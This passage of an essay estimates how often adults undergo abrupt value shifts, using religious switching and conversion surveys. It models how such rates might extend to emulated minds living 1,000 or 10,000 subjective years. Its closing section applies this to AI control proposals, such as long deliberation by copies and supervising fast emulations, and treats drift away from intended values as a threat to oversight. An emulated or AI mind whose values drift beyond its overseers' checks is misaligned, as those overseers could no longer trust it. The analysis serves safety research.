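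Miller and C'de Baca's study is good evidence that sudden, lasting changes in values happen, but it gives no rate. They recruited participants by asking for stories in a local newspaper, and people whose transformation had worn off had less reason to reply. Marghetis, Changaran Kumarath and Schille-Hudson (*Critical transitions in belief and identity*, 2022) asked about sudden transformations in morality, religion, politics and other areas and found them surprisingly widespread. Larger transformations tended to accompany changes in people's social networks or in how much their beliefs conflicted.

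National surveys have found that religious transformations are common. Gallup's *Religious Awakenings Bolster Americans' Faith* reports that in 2002, 41 percent of Americans said it was completely true that a profound religious experience or awakening had changed the direction of their lives. When Gallup asked in 1962 about a moment of sudden religious insight or awakening, 20 percent said they had had one, and in later surveys about a third did. But Gallup says such experiences are more often gradual than sudden.

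Smith's *Spiritual and Religious Transformations in America* (2005) analysed a 2004 survey of 1,328 adults. Half reported a new personal commitment to religion, a life-changing religious experience or being born again. Of these, 37 percent (about 18 percent of all adults) said it had changed their goals in life a great deal. But when Smith asked people to describe what had happened, 79 percent described what led up to the change and what followed, and gave no meaningful account of the moment itself. Many of the transformations may therefore have had no single moment.

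Sudden changes may be no larger than gradual ones. Zinnbauer and Pargament (1998) compared students who had converted, students who had gradually become more religious, and students who had not changed. The first two groups both differed from the students who had not changed, but the study found no strong differences between those two groups.

### Memory, youth and people who return

Most of the surveys depend on people's memories of their earlier beliefs. People who drifted away have no date to remember, so they may give the year they left home or stopped attending church, even if their beliefs changed earlier. They may also reinterpret the past. Among Americans who grew up in a religion and remember the experience as mostly negative, 69 percent now have no religion, compared with 10 percent of those who remember it as mostly positive. Alper and colleagues note that a bad experience may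 drive people away, but that people who leave may also remember their childhood religion more negatively afterward. If some decide that they never really believed, the surveys won't record their change.

Young respondents create a different problem, because they can't report changes they haven't yet made. In Smith's survey, the average age at the transformation was 19.5 for respondents under 30 and 40.6 for those aged 65 and over. Smith's finding that 61 percent of transformations happened before age 30 gives little support to the youth view. The figure would be about 60 percent even if respondents were equally likely to have had their transformation at any age from 13 to their age at the survey, because so many of them were young or middle-aged.

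Religious transformations may therefore be less concentrated in youth than religious switching, 85 percent of which happens by 30 in Pew's data. This conclusion is weakened because Smith asked people with several transformations about the latest one, which raises the reported ages. Also, if transformations happened at a steady rate throughout life, far more old people than young people should have had one, but neither Smith nor Gallup found much difference by age. The rates by age band calculated earlier from Pew's figures avoid this problem because they use person-years.

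Surveys that compare only childhood and present religion also miss people who left and came back. In Pew's 2009 report, 53 percent of adults had changed religion at some point, and about one in six of those had returned to their childhood religion. Counting them raises the cumulative hazard of a first change by about 30 percent, from 0.58 to 0.76.

*The Tides of Religion* (Cranney, Dyer and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on people who leave a religion and later return. Its estimates of the share who return range from 17 to 27 percent. The publisher, the Wheatley Institute, promotes religion, but the estimates come from several separate studies and agree fairly well. In one survey of 2,030 American adults, about 30 percent of those who grew up religious had left at some point, and 27 percent of the leavers had returned. Comparing only their childhood and current religion would miss those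 returns and show that 22 percent had left.

Returns to religion matter most when estimating how often people change after thirty. Cranney and colleagues report that people are especially likely to return when they have school-age children. After early adulthood, people in one long-running American study joined religion at about the same rate as they left it. Comparisons between childhood and present religion miss many of these changes, so they may underestimate how often settled adults change.

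Some people who return to religion leave again. In a study of American teenagers, 14 percent left religion between the first two rounds of interviews, and 40 percent of those who left had returned by the third. By the fourth, only about half of those who had returned were still religious. Someone who leaves briefly and then returns may have changed values abruptly twice or not at all.

### New labels and old values

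A person can change religion without changing values. Cranney and colleagues describe a "religious residue" in people who leave a religion, whose values and habits continue to resemble those of believers. For example, they give to charity more often than people who never had a religion. The residue weakens over time, as former believers come to care less about loyalty to their group, respect for authority and purity. When values do change, much of the change may therefore come years after the person changes religion.

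Lim and colleagues found that some people waver between naming a religion and naming none. These people also change their answers more than their beliefs. In Kiley and Vaisey's terms, they have a settled disposition that lies near the boundary between two answers.

Many changes of church have practical causes. In Pew's 2009 report, nearly four in ten people who had moved between Protestant denominations said that relocating was one reason, and a third mentioned marrying someone from a different religious background. Former Catholics' reasons varied with the church they joined. Of those who joined evangelical churches, 62 percent had stopped believing in Catholic teachings, compared with 20 percent of those who joined mainline Protestant churches, which are generally more liberal. In the mainline group, 44 percent had married a non-Catholic. If more late switches than early ones follow a marriage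 or a move, the residual rate overstates how often settled adults change their values.

People's values can also change while their religious affiliation stays the same. In Smith's survey, only about 10 percent of people who reported a transformation said they had changed religion because of it, and Smith's figures imply that about 55 percent still belonged to the religion they grew up in. Counts of religious switching leave out changes like these. But most of them made people more committed to a faith they already had, so it is unclear how many were changes of central commitments. Metanexus Institute's *Experiences of Spiritual Transformations in America*, a later summary of the survey, reports that the changes were as large among people whose experience was long ago as among those whose experience was recent, so they seem to last.

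A change in factual beliefs can look like a change in values. Suppose a woman gives money to missionaries because she wants to save people from hell. If she stops believing in hell, she may give the money to a hospital instead, but she still wants to spare people suffering. In the 2025 survey, 46 percent of Americans who had left their childhood religion gave loss of belief in its teachings as an important reason, and some of them may have kept the same basic values. Proposals like Christiano's are meant to let a mind correct its mistakes, so a change caused by learning something true may be a success.

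Survey answers can also change because the subject of the question has changed. Kiley and Vaisey's strongest evidence of updating was for confidence in the executive branch of the US government. It came almost entirely from people interviewed in 2008, 2010 and 2012, for whom φ was 0.95. Barack Obama had replaced George W. Bush between the first two interviews, so people may have applied the same standards to a different president.

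### How far the errors could move the rate

These errors could make the residual rate several times too high or too low. If only a third of late switches were sudden, and only 46 percent of those involved a loss of belief, the rate would fall from 0.2 to about 0.03 percent a year. If counting returners raised the rate by 30 percent, and counting transformations within the same religion then more than doubled it, the rate would be nearly 0.6 percent a year. Both calculations apply figures for all ages to people over thirty, so they give only rough limits.

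The table shows how each problem affects estimates of the rate of abrupt value shifts. The entries on age are partly inferences, because few of the studies compared the errors at different ages.

| Problem | Effect on the estimated rate | Ages most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary changes and careless answers look like real ones | Up, mainly in studies with only two interviews | All ages |
| Gradual drifting counts as a sudden change | Up | Mostly under 30, when most people leave religion |
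| People date a change by its outward signs | Down at the true age, up at a later one | Down in the teens, up in the twenties and after |
| People forget or reinterpret their earlier beliefs | Down | Probably childhood and the teens |
| Young respondents have not had time to change late | Down, if the estimate uses shares of switchers instead of person-years | Over 30 |
| People who left and came back look unchanged | Down | Departures in the teens and twenties, returns in the thirties and forties |
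| Religion changes but values do not | Up | All ages, perhaps more over 30 because of marriage and moving |
| Values change but religion does not | Down | All ages |
| Factual beliefs change but values do not | Up | Unknown |
| Extremism databases record acts instead of beliefs | Down overall, because many radicals never act | Down most in youth, because acts can come years after beliefs |

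## Whether age, experience or circumstances of life drive the decline

People in their thirties leave churches and change religion far less often than 20-year-olds. Surveys measure this decline by age, but the cause may be something else that changes over the same years, such as the brain, daily circumstances, accumulated experience or the time left to live. Sorting, in which the people most prone to change leave early, probably explains some of the decline in group rates, but perhaps not all. The possible causes lead to similar predictions over an ordinary life but different ones over 1,000 years.

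### Clocks that run together in a human life

As people get older, their brains age, they gain experience, they go through most of the usual moves and marriages, and they have fewer years left to live. These changes happen together, so a survey can't separate their effects by recording age alone. They overlap most in youth. According to *Religious development from adolescence to early adulthood among Muslim and Christian youth*, young people gain abstract reasoning and independence from their parents in adolescence, and soon afterwards many leave home, form long-term relationships and start college or work. Any of these changes could lead someone to question their religion.

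Suppose a project copies a person at 35 and runs the emulated brain for 1,000 subjective years without letting it age. The copy can still learn, and it keeps accumulating experience. The number of upheavals in its life depends largely on whoever runs it, and its expected time left rises from about 45 years to 1,000.

For minds that run faster than human ones, it also matters whether the rate follows subjective or calendar time. Robin Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* describes an economy of emulations ("ems"), told Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, that ems would typically run at 1,000 times human speed and that their era might last only a year or two. At 0.2 percent a year, an em that ran throughout that era could expect two to four abrupt shifts if the rate follows subjective time, and almost none if it follows calendar time.

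Subjective years are hard to define. Mogensen (2023), in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, points out that a fast digital mind perceiving the world in its normal way would surely not feel time passing quickly or slowly. We therefore can't count subjective years by how time feels. For an emulation, a workable substitute is to count one year for each human year's worth of brain activity it goes through. But this measures how much the mind has processed, and two minds could process the same amount while one learned a great deal and the other nothing.

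### Brain maturation

Young children are in some ways more open-minded learners than adults. Gopnik (2020), in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, argues that the long human childhood evolved to let people explore broadly before they have to focus on pursuing goals with what they already know. In an experiment by Gopnik and colleagues (2017), younger children did better than adolescents and adults on a non-social task. *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys but not humans show cognitive flexibility* explains that the children were more likely to try different strategies, while older participants preferred a familiar solution.

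Liquin and Gopnik found similar results using a "learning trap", a task in which sticking with the obvious answer leads to a wrong conclusion. Preschoolers and early school-age children explored more than adults and learned the true structure of the task better. But *Development of Elective Flexibility and Related Cognitive Functions Across Three Cultures*, which describes this work, concludes that the evidence on how such flexibility develops is conflicting, probably in part because researchers have used such different tasks and populations.

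Declining flexibility in these tasks does not easily explain the timing of religious switching. Flexibility is already falling before adolescence, whereas Dutch church members were most likely to leave at 19–20. Children may have doubts but no freedom to act on them, which could explain the late peak. The early decline is harder to reconcile with the roughly twentyfold fall in the odds of leaving between 20 and the early thirties.

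Flexibility also doesn't simply decline in adulthood. *The developmental trajectories of executive function from adolescence to old age* tested people aged 10 to 86 on tasks that required them to change from one rule to another. Switch costs, the loss of speed or accuracy just after a change of rule, decreased with age, while mixing costs, the loss from having to keep two rules in mind, increased. Working memory, planning and self-control began to decline as early as the twenties, which is roughly when changes of values become less common, but it isn't obvious why a weaker working memory would make someone less likely to leave a church.

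Some of the decline that looks like an effect of maturation may come from knowledge. In a study described in *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children*, children aged 7 to 11 tried to open a puzzle box that had several solutions. Those who had first watched someone open it came up with fewer new solutions. Adults can also become more flexible when prompted to try something new, and some participants in the experiment with monkeys did so without a prompt. A prompt shouldn't be enough to make adults more flexible if their rigidity came entirely from brain maturation.

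Young adults reacted more strongly to Watergate, which is probably the best evidence for maturation. However, they also had less political experience to weigh against the scandal, which could explain the difference.

If brain maturation fully explains the decline, the mind copied at 35 keeps a 35-year-old's yearly chance of an abrupt change in values for all 1,000 years. The Dutch and American estimates for people around that age are roughly 0.25 to 0.4 percent a year. Getting a lower rate would require copying an older person, and would work only if the brain keeps maturing after 35.

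### Leaving home, marriage and work

Need and De Graaf suggested that Dutch church members leave most often at 19–20 because many young people move out of their parents' home at that age. A student who moves from her churchgoing parents' home to a shared flat no longer lives with people who expect her at church. They also found that members with a non-religious spouse were more likely to leave than those with a religious one.

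The sociologist Darren Sherkat takes a similar view. Religion News Service, in an article on his book *Changing Faith*, says that people's families, ethnicities, neighbourhoods and occupations constrain their religious choices, often without their realizing it.

If all the risk came from life transitions, they could explain both the peak in youth and the low rate afterwards. At the American rate of 1.6 percent a year, the cumulative hazard from 18 to 29 is about 0.19. Suppose, for illustration, that people go through an arbitrary six major transitions in those years, such as leaving home, starting a first job and marrying. Each would carry a risk of about 3.2 percent. The residual rate of 0.2 percent a year after fifty would then correspond to one such transition every 16 years, which is plausible for people who are retiring, moving and losing spouses. The rate could therefore fall eightfold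 without anyone becoming less open to change.

Age and life transitions are hard to separate even in studies that follow the same people. Stolzenberg, Blair-Loy and Waite (1995) followed a group of young Americans to the age of 32 to find out whether starting a family draws people into churches or whether people become more observant as they age. They found that the effect of marrying or having children depends on the person's age. Divorce and living with a partner outside marriage also had an effect.

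A randomized programme in Kenya gives firmer evidence that circumstances can cause or prevent switching. IZA World of Labor's *How human capital reshapes religious affiliation* describes a survey that tracked more than 5,000 people from early adolescence into adulthood between 1998 and 2021. About 30 percent moved from traditional Christian churches to Pentecostal ones. Those randomly given deworming treatment at school had better health, education and living standards, and were more likely to stay in the traditional churches. Because the treatment was assigned by chance, it must have affected how often people switched. This shows that childhood circumstances can change the overall level of switching in later life, but it doesn't explain why switching falls with age.

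Marriage is limited evidence that circumstances change values, because someone who is already losing her faith may be more willing to marry a non-believer. Life transitions may also change a person's church more than their values. According to an abstract listed by the National Study of Youth and Religion, Hoge and colleagues (1995) interviewed 500 Americans aged 33 to 42 who had grown up Presbyterian. People who had switched churches because of a marriage or a move tended to choose another mainline Protestant church. Those who switched because they were dissatisfied more often left mainline Protestantism, and many of them reported a conversion or a renewal of commitment.

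On this account, the operators' decisions matter more than the passage of time for the mind copied at 35. If nothing much happens to it for 1,000 years, its rate of abrupt shifts stays close to zero, but with one major transition every 16 years, it can expect about two in that time. Waking up as an emulation, without a body and perhaps without a family, is presumably a larger transition than leaving home, so much of the risk could come in the first few years.

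### Why the thousandth observation counts for less

People may also settle because they have already seen a lot. Suppose a woman gives her church's leaders a mark out of ten each time she deals with them, and her opinion of them is the average. When the nth mark, x, arrives, the average changes like this:

new average = old average + (x − old average)/n

Suppose a person's opinion is the average of her ratings of every encounter. If nine encounters have averaged 8 and the tenth is a 2, her opinion drops to 7.4. After 999 encounters averaging 8, the same 2 lowers it only to 7.994. She still gives every encounter equal weight, so her opinion moves less because there are more of them, not because she has become stubborn.

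A learner whose opinion is the average of all her marks so far changes it less and less. If the marks vary at random around a fixed level with a standard deviation of σ, her average after n marks is typically within about σ/√n of that level. Her opinion will typically move only about that much further, however long she lives. With one mark a year, a 35-year-old's opinion would typically move only about another 0.17σ, and half the variance of that remaining movement would occur by age 70.

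The sum is different if she believes that the world changes, because old evidence may then be out of date. She might always move her opinion a twentieth of the way towards the latest mark:

new opinion = old opinion + 0.05 × (x − old opinion)

The thousandth mark now changes her opinion as much as the hundredth would. Her opinion keeps fluctuating for as long as she lives, and if an abrupt shift happens whenever it drops below some threshold, the shifts continue at a steady low rate. A long-lived mind with this kind of memory would keep shifting at that rate, even though experience had made it calmer than it was at first.

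A single surprise can overturn a belief supported by a thousand observations if those observations were equally likely under another explanation. Suppose the woman starts out 99 percent sure that her priest is honest and 1 percent sure that he is a careful fraud, who behaves exactly like an honest man until he has a chance to steal. Every kind act is equally likely under both explanations, so the odds that he is honest stay at 99 to 1 whether she sees ten kind acts or a thousand. She then finds bank records that are 1,000 times as likely if he is a fraud. The odds become 99 to 1,000, so she should be about 91 percent sure he is a fraud.

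Experience alone does not easily explain how steeply the rate falls. Between the ages of about 19.5 and 32.5, the weight of one more year of experience falls by 40 percent if the count starts at birth, and by two-thirds if it starts at 13, while the Dutch odds of leaving fell by about 95 percent. The rate of abrupt shifts could fall faster than the weight does, because a belief that has moved well away from its tipping point needs several bad years in a row to bring it back. But simple averaging would also predict a further decline after the early thirties, and the Dutch odds were about the same in the forties, which fits a limited memory better.

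### Hanson's subjective century

Hanson thinks that experience eventually makes a mind too inflexible to be useful. He told Klein that ems would have a useful career of "perhaps a subjective century", after which they would have to retire to a slower speed. He expects most ems to be copies of people in productive middle age, and such an em would spend most of a 1,000-year run past the end of its career.

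The estimate is based on a general hypothesis in *Why Does Software Rot?* that as systems adapt to one context, they tend to become more fragile and harder to adapt to new ones. Hanson sees this tendency in human and animal brains, software, product design, species and individual cells. In software, each change to an old program makes the next one harder, until it is easier to start again. The analogy gives a reason to expect decline, but it doesn't explain why the estimate should be a century rather than fifty or five hundred years.

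The computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2015) doubts the hypothesis itself, which he calls "Hanson's law of computing". He asks whether it means that the minds of immortal people would grow old. His counterexample is the open-source software that runs the internet, such as the Apache web server, which programmers have kept adapting for many years.

People are poor evidence for whether ageing or experience drives mental decline, because everyone who gains decades of experience also ages physically. An emulation that never aged would be the first real test. In the online discussion *Can you think of exceptions?*, one participant argued that cell ageing may not explain all human mental decline, and that brains should suffer from "mind rot" if they organize themselves the way engineers organize software. A critic in *Critical take on The Age of Em* thought that an emulation could avoid this decline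 by keeping its most important memories and attitudes and clearing out the rest. Another participant replied that the brain might be no more modular than most software, so those memories and attitudes might be hard to separate from the rest.

Hanson's century is an estimate of how long a worker stays productive, and a mind could lose the ability to learn new jobs without its values being affected. If the rigidity did extend to values, abrupt shifts would become rare, but so would the corrections that long deliberation is supposed to make. "Fragile" could also mean something worse, that the mind seldom changes but copes poorly when it has to.

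### Years left to benefit

In 1990 the economist Laurence Iannaccone proposed that people build up religious capital, which consists of knowledge of a church's teachings, confidence in its rites, and friendships with its members. This capital makes taking part more rewarding, but much of it is of no use in another religion. People therefore gain less from switching as this capital grows and as they have fewer years left to enjoy a religion that suits them better.

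Carvalho and McBride (2021), in *The Formation of Religious Beliefs and Preferences*, express the investment part as a model with two periods:

capital in period 2 = (1 − d) × capital in period 1 + participation in period 1

Here d is the share of the capital that fades between the periods. In each period, a person with capital λ who participates by an amount x gains λx and loses ½cx². If no period follows, the best x is λ/c. A second period raises the best x in the first, because participating now makes later participation more enjoyable. If λ is 1, c is 2 in both periods and d is 0.5, the best x in the first period is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for someone who has no second period.

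The same equation can show how age affects switching. Suppose a person adds one unit of capital a year from age 13, loses 5 percent of the total each year, and loses the rest on leaving the religion. Switching is then worthwhile only if the yearly gain from the new religion, multiplied by the years left, exceeds the capital lost. The figures in the table are illustrative and assume that people live to 80.

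| Situation | Capital lost by switching | Years left | Yearly gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 20 | 6.0 | 60 | 0.10 |
| Age 35 | 13.5 | 45 | 0.30 |
| Age 65 | 18.6 | 15 | 1.24 |
| Copied at 35, with 1,000 years to live | 13.5 | 1,000 | 0.01 |

To justify switching, a new religion must offer a 65-year-old twelve times the improvement it must offer a 20-year-old. For the copied mind, almost any improvement is enough. More investment wouldn't change this much, because the capital stops growing at 20 units, when the 5 percent that fades each year equals the one unit added. Because the investment at stake is limited even when the future is not, this account predicts more switching when life has no near end.

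That conclusion depends on how much the mind values later years. If it discounts future gains at 5 percent a year, a gain of one unit a year is worth about 17.8 units over 45 years and 20 over 1,000. Extending the period from 45 to 1,000 years then lowers the gain needed at 35 only from 0.76 to 0.68.

There is reasonable evidence for the investment part. In *Religious Capital as Human, Cultural, Social, and Emotional*, Corcoran (2012) used a survey of current and former members of 12 Mormon congregations. As the theory predicts, religious knowledge specific to the denomination did more to keep people in it than knowledge they could take elsewhere. Corcoran measured this knowledge directly, whereas earlier studies had used substitutes such as length of membership, which rival theories also predict will keep people in a church. According to Hayward and Krause, quoted in HuffPost, changing congregation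 in old age may also disrupt the networks that support people.

None of this tests whether the number of years left to live matters. A person of 20 has about 60 years left and a person of 32 about 48, a drop of only a fifth, so the shrinking future can't be the main reason switching falls steeply between those ages. Carvalho and McBride attribute young adults' switching to life changes that disrupt their religious capital, so their explanation also depends on transitions. Many believers also expect the rewards of choosing the right religion to continue after death, which gives them as much reason to switch at 80 as at 20.

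### Four predictions for a mind copied at 35

The table shows what each account would imply, if it fully explained the decline, for a mind that does not age biologically and lives another 1,000 subjective years.

| Account | What sets the rate | Predicted rate of abrupt shifts | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain maturation | The physical state of the brain | Stays at the level of a 35-year-old | Making the brain more like a younger one |
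| Life transitions | Major changes in circumstances | Possibly high just after copying, then close to zero in a settled life | Each new upheaval |
| Accumulated experience | The amount of relevant evidence already seen | Keeps falling, or levels off if old evidence fades | A surprise that a rival view predicted |
| Remaining time | The years ahead, compared with the investment at stake | Rises when the mind learns how long it has, then falls as a known end approaches | A longer future or more patience |

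The timing of the decline supports life transitions as a cause, because leaving home, starting work and marrying mostly happen in the years when the rate is high. Young adults' stronger reaction to Watergate suggests that transitions are not the only cause, and either maturation or experience could explain the rest. If several of these causes contribute, the copied mind would keep any steadiness that came from its brain and its past, but could lose what came from a settled life.

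### Whether a year of repetitive thought counts as exposure

The experience account needs a measure of experience, and surveys don't have one. They count person-years, and a year in which someone emigrated, went to war and read philosophy counts the same as a year in front of the television. If a person meets e challenges to their values in a year, and each has a chance q of causing an abrupt shift, the hazard rate is approximately:

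h = q × e

Surveys measure only h, so they can't show whether a residual rate of 0.2 percent comes from ten serious challenges a year, each with a 0.02 percent chance of changing a person's values, or from a thousand minor ones with a 0.0002 percent chance each. The distinction makes no difference for an ordinary life, but it could for an emulation. An emulation might meet no challenges in a year spent on a single proof, or more in a week of debating with a thousand copies of itself than a person meets in a lifetime.

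No study has measured a rate of abrupt value shifts per unit of experience. The closest is Ghitza and colleagues' model of voting, but it describes generations and still uses calendar years as its unit. Researchers do count exposures in learning experiments, but those experiments concern puzzles and shortcuts, which people can give up without risking their friendships.

Repetition makes the counting harder still. Thoughts that resemble each other carry less information than independent ones. If every pair of n observations has a correlation of r, together they are worth only this many independent observations:

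n/(1 + (n − 1) × r)

If observations have a correlation of just 0.1 with one another, a thousand of them carry about as much information as ten independent ones, and adding more would never raise that above ten. A mind that went over the same considerations for centuries would therefore learn almost nothing new after the first few dozen rounds. If it weighed the evidence correctly, though, it would remain open to new evidence. The first truly independent observation would count as roughly its eleventh and move its opinion about 9 percent of the way toward what that observation indicated, whereas the thousandth in a series of independent observations would move it only 0.1 percent. A mind that mistook repetition for confirmation would be much harder to move, and people who have told themselves the same thing for years often seem to make that mistake.

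## What the same data imply for a thousand or ten thousand years

Suppose a project copies a fifty-year-old whose rate of abrupt value shifts is 0.2 percent a year, about the residual rate that surveys suggest for settled adults. The copy then lives another 1,000 or 10,000 subjective years. Its chance of keeping its values depends on how that rate changes after fifty. Survey data are compatible with a chance anywhere from almost zero to 96 percent.

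### Three curves that agree at fifty

If the rate stays at 0.2 percent a year, the cumulative hazard after 1,000 years is 0.002 × 1,000 = 2, and the chance of no shift is exp(−2), or 14 percent. After 10,000 years the cumulative hazard is 20, and the chance of no shift is about one in 500 million.

The rate might instead fall in inverse proportion to age. A rate of 0.1/age is 0.2 percent at fifty and 0.1 percent at 100. This is the k/t formula with time counted from birth, so the cumulative hazard is:

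after 1,000 years: H = 0.1 × ln(1,050/50) = 0.30

after 10,000 years: H = 0.1 × ln(10,050/50) = 0.53

The survival probabilities are then 74 percent and 59 percent.

The rate might also fall exponentially, for example to about 37 percent of its previous level every twenty years. If t is the number of years since fifty:

h(t) = 0.002 × exp(−t/20)

H(t) = 0.002 × 20 × (1 − exp(−t/20))

Within a century the term in brackets is almost 1, so H levels off at 0.04. The survival probability is exp(−0.04), or 96 percent, after both 1,000 and 10,000 years.

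| Curve | Rate at 50 | Rate at 80 | Rate at 1,050 | Unchanged after 1,000 years | Unchanged after 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 14% | almost 0% |
| Falling as 1/age | 0.2% | 0.125% | 0.01% | 74% | 59% |
| Falling exponentially | 0.2% | 0.045% | almost 0% | 96% | 96% |

The curves differ much less over an ordinary lifetime. Of 1,000 people followed from fifty to eighty, about 58 would change if the rate stayed constant, 46 if it fell as 1/age, and 31 if it fell exponentially. Chance alone typically moves such counts by six or seven. Uncertainty about the rate at fifty, which could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 percent, affects the counts far more than the choice of curve does.

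Researchers would therefore have to rely on the timing of the shifts. Of the shifts between fifty and eighty, 51 percent would come before 65 at a constant rate, 56 percent under the 1/age curve and 68 percent under the exponential one. To have a good chance of telling 51 from 56 percent, a study would need about 600 shifts, which means following more than 10,000 people for thirty years. The Dutch study had only about eight departures after forty, and Pew reported its 74 or so switches at fifty or later as a single group.

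The limited evidence is mixed. The Dutch odds of leaving a church level off by the early thirties, which looks like a constant rate. The American rate for ages 30 to 49 is roughly 0.4 percent, closer to the exponential curve's average over those years (0.34 percent) than to the 1/age curve's (0.26 percent) or the constant curve's.

A large enough study could distinguish these three curves, but not curves that agree at every age it covers. Suppose the rate falls as 1/age until age 100 and then stays at 0.1 percent per year. This curve is identical to the 1/age curve up to 100, but it leaves 36 percent of minds unchanged after 1,000 years instead of 74 percent, and one in 22,000 after 10,000 years instead of 59 percent.

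### Averaging the curves

Someone who can't tell which curve is right can give each one a weight, according to how plausible it seems, and average the predictions. Statisticians call this model averaging. With equal weights, the chance of no shift is:

after 1,000 years: (14 + 74 + 96)/3 = 61 percent

after 10,000 years: (0 + 59 + 96)/3 = 52 percent

Averaging the three cumulative hazards instead would give 46 percent after 1,000 years and 0.1 percent after 10,000, but this would be correct only for a mind that followed each curve for a third of the time.

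The averages come mostly from the weights, so they aren't really findings. The next table first holds the rate at age fifty at 0.2 percent and varies the weights, then keeps the weights equal and varies the rate across its whole plausible range.

| Assumptions | Unchanged after 1,000 years | Unchanged after 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 80% weight on the constant curve, 10% on each of the others | 28% | 15% |
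| 80% weight on the 1/age curve | 70% | 57% |
| 80% weight on the exponential curve | 86% | 83% |
| Equal weights, rate at fifty of 0.1% | 74% | 58% |
| Equal weights, rate at fifty of 0.5% | 46% | 39% |

A fivefold change in the rate moves the 10,000-year estimate by 19 percentage points, while changing the weights on the curves moves it by 68, so any good reason to prefer one curve would help more than better surveys of fifty-year-olds. The rate matters even less over longer periods, because the constant and 1/age curves both eventually reach zero and the average approaches 96 percent of the weight given to the exponential curve.

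The weights should also change as a mind gets older. If a mind reaches year 1,000 without a shift, the constant curve becomes less believable, because under that curve the chance of getting there was only 14 percent. Starting from equal weights, the constant curve's weight falls from 33 to 7 percent, and the exponential curve's rises to 52 percent. The chance of going a second millennium without a shift is then 91 percent, compared with 61 percent for the first. Because survival is evidence about which curve the mind is on, a trial run would be more useful than another survey.

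### When a study finds no shifts at all

A project might look for unusually steady people and find a group in which nobody changes. The rate in that group could still be above zero. If the true rate is h, the chance of seeing no shifts in N person-years is exp(−hN). This chance is 5 percent when hN is about 3, so a study with no events can rule out, at the usual 95 percent level, only rates above:

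h = 3/N

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,200 person-years, as in the Dutch data after forty, the limit is 0.09 percent a year.

For a 90 percent chance of no shift in 1,000 years, a constant rate can't exceed about 0.0105 percent a year. By the rule of three, a project would need about 28,000 person-years of observation without a shift (3 divided by that rate) to support a rate that low.

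| Goal | Highest acceptable constant rate | Person-years needed with no shifts | People followed from 50 to 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% unchanged after 1,000 years | 0.0105% | 28,000 | 950 |
| 99% unchanged after 1,000 years | 0.0010% | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| 90% unchanged after 10,000 years | 0.0011% | 280,000 | 9,500 |
| 99% unchanged after 10,000 years | 0.0001% | 3,000,000 | 100,000 |

Studies of this size are possible, but they would very likely find some shifts. At 0.2 percent a year, 28,000 person-years would contain about 57. Even if nobody changed, the interviews would have to be almost perfect to record no shifts. If interviewers wrongly recorded one shift per 1,000 person-years, the smallest study in the table would report 28 shifts that never happened. A single recorded shift, real or mistaken, would raise the 3 in the formula to about 4.7.

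The rule of three also applies only to the ages in the study, so it gives an upper limit for the average rate between ages 50 and 80 but not for the rate at age 500.

### Past the longest human life

The oldest person on record died at 122. A mind copied at fifty would reach that age after 72 years. Even if researchers had thoroughly studied every age up to 122, 93 percent of the mind's next 1,000 years, and more than 99 percent of its next 10,000, would lie beyond their data. A larger sample can't fix this, because following a million people until death would still provide no data about age 200.

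Of the total risk over 1,000 years, 7 percent falls before age 122 if the rate is constant, 29 percent if it follows the 1/age curve, and 97 percent if it follows the exponential curve. The exponential curve is reassuring because it assumes that nearly all the danger lies at ages people have already reached. If a constant rate of 0.01 percent a year were added to it, the share of unchanged minds would be 87 percent after 1,000 years and 35 percent after 10,000. Ruling out a rate that low, even among living people, would take 30,000 person-years of observation without a shift.

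We also can't infer the missing rates from the possible causes of the decline, because those causes imply different rates for a mind that never ages. We won't have evidence about age 500 until a mind has been run for 450 subjective years.

### Proposals that need the answer

Some proposals for controlling AI depend on a mind staying trustworthy for that long. In Christiano's 2012 scheme, a person deliberates for a very long time. He presented it as the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. The scheme appeals partly because the person has time to correct mistakes and reach settled conclusions, but they also have more time to go wrong.

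One critic of such schemes contrasts two ways of using a copy of a person. Someone could ask for what the copy would do after thinking about morality for ten thousand years, which makes its values likely to change. Or they could ask ten copies to spend a subjective week each on ten theorems and return a proof or a counterexample.

Ten copies working on a proof for a week live about 0.19 subjective years in total. At 0.2 percent a year, the chance that any of them has an abrupt shift is about one in 2,600. A shift would also do little harm, because others can check a proof without trusting its author, but nobody has a comparable way to check a conclusion about morality.

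Defenders of long deliberation reply that the copy could spend its first few years working out how to protect its values. If it spent five years at 0.2 percent a year and then cut the rate to a tenth of that, the cumulative hazard over 1,000 years would be 0.01 + 0.20 = 0.21, and the chance of no shift would rise from 14 to 81 percent. Over 10,000 years the chance would still be only 13 percent, so one early improvement would not be enough.

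The critic replies that a person in such a setup may not foresee the danger. People who proposed simulating humans for long periods had often not considered value drift. The critic also points out that nobody would want AI safety researchers to spend ten years locked in a house without internet access, and that a simulation could be far more alienating. A person thinking alone might go mad within a few years, so a group of virtual people would probably be safer. The group would need rules for settling disagreements from the first day.

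Imitation has a similar problem. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* is optimistic about emulating people, but it concedes that an emulation made only once would tend to drift away from the original without countermeasures. The emulation would have to keep studying the original just to remember accurately what she wanted. The proposal also concedes that running an emulation 10,000 times faster than everything around it could drive it insane.

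Speed also makes supervision harder. At 10,000 times human speed, an emulation that reports to its original once a day lives 27 subjective years between reports. At a constant rate of 0.2 percent per subjective year, it has about a 5 percent chance of an abrupt shift in that time.

### Keeping the original in storage

An alternative is to store the mind and run it only when someone needs its judgement. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would make it possible to preserve detailed values for millions of years. An institution could restart an emulated person and ask what they think about a new technology. Written records can't preserve values this well, because nobody can put such questions to, for example, the people who wrote the Bible.

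Storing a mind is relatively easy because computers can keep several copies of the same data and correct any copy that differs from the rest. The chance of losing information falls exponentially with the number of copies. A stored mind also lives no subjective years, so it has no thoughts that could change its values.

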